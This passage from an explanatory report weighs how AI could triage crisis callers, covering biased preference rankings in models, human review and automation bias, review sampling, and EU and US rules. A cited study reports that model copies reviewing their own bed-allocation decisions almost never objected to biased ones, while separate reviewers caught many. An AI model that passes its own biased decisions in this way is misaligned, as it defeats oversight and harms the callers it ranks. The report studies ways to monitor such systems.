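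Even a coherent ranking may have little influence on what a model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found stable rankings in seven models, including rankings of lives by nationality and religion. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay or translation won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the models were urged to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 77% of the time.

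That result is reassuring about models that write essays, but less so about triage, where the model has to choose between people and has no neutral option, because someone must go first. The instability is also a problem, since a caller's place could depend on a line in the prompt that has nothing to do with them. White Circle found that every model it tested had biases, and that these grew when the model had to answer in a fixed data format, as most queue software would require. None of these experiments used real callers with different symptoms, so they can't show how large the effect would be in a working queue.

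A service can avoid much of the risk by not letting the model compare people. The model would extract facts, such as whether the patient is breathing normally and how long ago a fall happened, and a published formula would use them to set each person's place in the queue. The formula would not use nationality or religion, and a random number generator would settle ties. The model could still misread the facts more often for some groups, and the formula would ignore anything it had no field for.

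Mazeika and colleagues propose instead to rewrite a model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly. In their test with simulated citizens based on US census data, this reduced the model's political bias. For a crisis queue, a real assembly would be a better source of priority weights than a simulated one, because callers could question its members and demand a change.

### Whether a person should decide every case

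Many people want a human to make each decision. Beekman reported that when council members questioned Seattle's AI prompts, the fire chief stressed that dispatchers were still in control, and one council member welcomed keeping humans in the loop. There are good reasons for this view, since a person can answer for a decision, hear things a transcript leaves out and notice when a case fits no pattern. In the Colorado child-protection trial, following the score alone would have done no better than the teams who used it as advice.

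Critics reply that a person's approval often adds little, and that human control can lead to deaths. Dispatchers in Copenhagen missed 22 cardiac arrests even though a correct alert was on their screens. Reviewers in a hurry may also approve whatever they see. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, said in a briefing that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, gets worse when a decision is urgent (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). This bias leads people to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because nothing prompted them.

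Checking also takes time from callers. In the invented service, the one counsellor does all the checks, at a minute each.

| Checks per 1,000 callers | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| None | 180 minutes |
| 100 | 189 minutes |
| 500 | 238 minutes |
| 1,000 (every caller) | 344 minutes |

Having a person check every caller nearly doubles the wait, while checking one in ten adds 5%. If the person checks only some cases, it matters which ones. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) studied this in a simulated disaster, where copies of an older language model, GPT-4o-mini, allocated scarce hospital beds. Each patient had a twin with the same condition who differed in one detail, such as nationality, so any difference in treatment was bias. Copies that reviewed their own decisions objected to less than 1% of them, while separate reviewers objected to 7% to 62%, depending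 on which policy they were checking.

With unlimited capacity, the software reviewers looked at every biased decision and caught 82% of them. When they could do only one review per round, they still caught 86% of the biased decisions they reviewed, but they reviewed only 66% of them. Arslan then put the riskiest decisions first in the review queue, which raised the share of biased decisions reviewed to 92%. The share of all biased decisions caught rose from 56% to 79%, although that gain could be chance (p = .092). A tired human reviewer might judge worse as well as review fewer decisions.

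A crisis service could divide its 100 checks in a similar way. Fifty would go to callers the AI would move down the queue. The other 50 could go to unflagged callers chosen at random, because checking the cases the AI is least sure of would not reveal its confident mistakes. The random sample would include about one urgent caller the AI had missed. That is too few to help many people directly, but over a year the checks would let the service estimate how many urgent callers the AI misses.

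For some decisions, the AI can act first and a person can cancel. If it suspects a cardiac arrest, it could send a crew at once, and the dispatcher could turn the ambulance round if questions about the patient's breathing rule out an arrest. Most of the alerts would probably be false, as they were in Copenhagen, but a quick cancellation would free those crews within minutes. This doesn't work for sending police to a texter's home, because nobody can undo the visit.

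The case for having a person make every decision is strongest when the decision is hard to reverse, the person knows things the model doesn't, and there is time to think. Deciding whether to investigate a family meets all three conditions. Ordering a queue of text messages usually meets none, so a person's time is better used reviewing proposed demotions, closures and a random sample. The evidence for delegating even this much to software is thin, since neither ambulance trial let software decide alone.

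### EU and US rules in December 2026

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, high-risk AI systems include those that evaluate and classify emergency calls, those that dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances or set their priority, and those that triage emergency patients. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much and override it. It does not require a person to approve every triage decision, so a service could let the AI order the queue and have staff check a selection of cases.

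These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act will cover a system already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A public ambulance service that installs a tool in November 2027 will therefore have more than two and a half years to comply, while a private hospital could keep using an unchanged tool indefinitely without complying.

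The regulation also gives organisations that use high-risk AI a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. Previously, only suppliers of such systems had this legal basis. The change should make it easier for a service to measure its own miss rates by ethnicity or disability.

In the United States, the FDA's rules apply to triage software only if it counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, sets out how the agency interprets that exclusion. The software has to meet four conditions:

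- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without directing or replacing their judgement.
- The professional can review the basis for a recommendation independently and does not rely mainly on the software.

An emergency department tool could meet the first condition, because the FDA does not generally treat routine vital signs taken at one moment as a pattern. The fourth condition is much harder to meet when decisions are urgent. In the FDA's example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid enforcement. The same software remains a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, because a professional under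 time pressure can't properly review how it reached the prediction. A tool that suggests a triage level within seconds is probably a device for the same reason.

The exclusion from the FDA's device rules covers only software that advises health professionals. Software that advises a patient at home, or an ambulance dispatcher without clinical training, doesn't qualify, though it is a device only if it has a medical purpose. Allegheny County's child-protection score has no medical purpose, so the FDA's rules don't apply to it.
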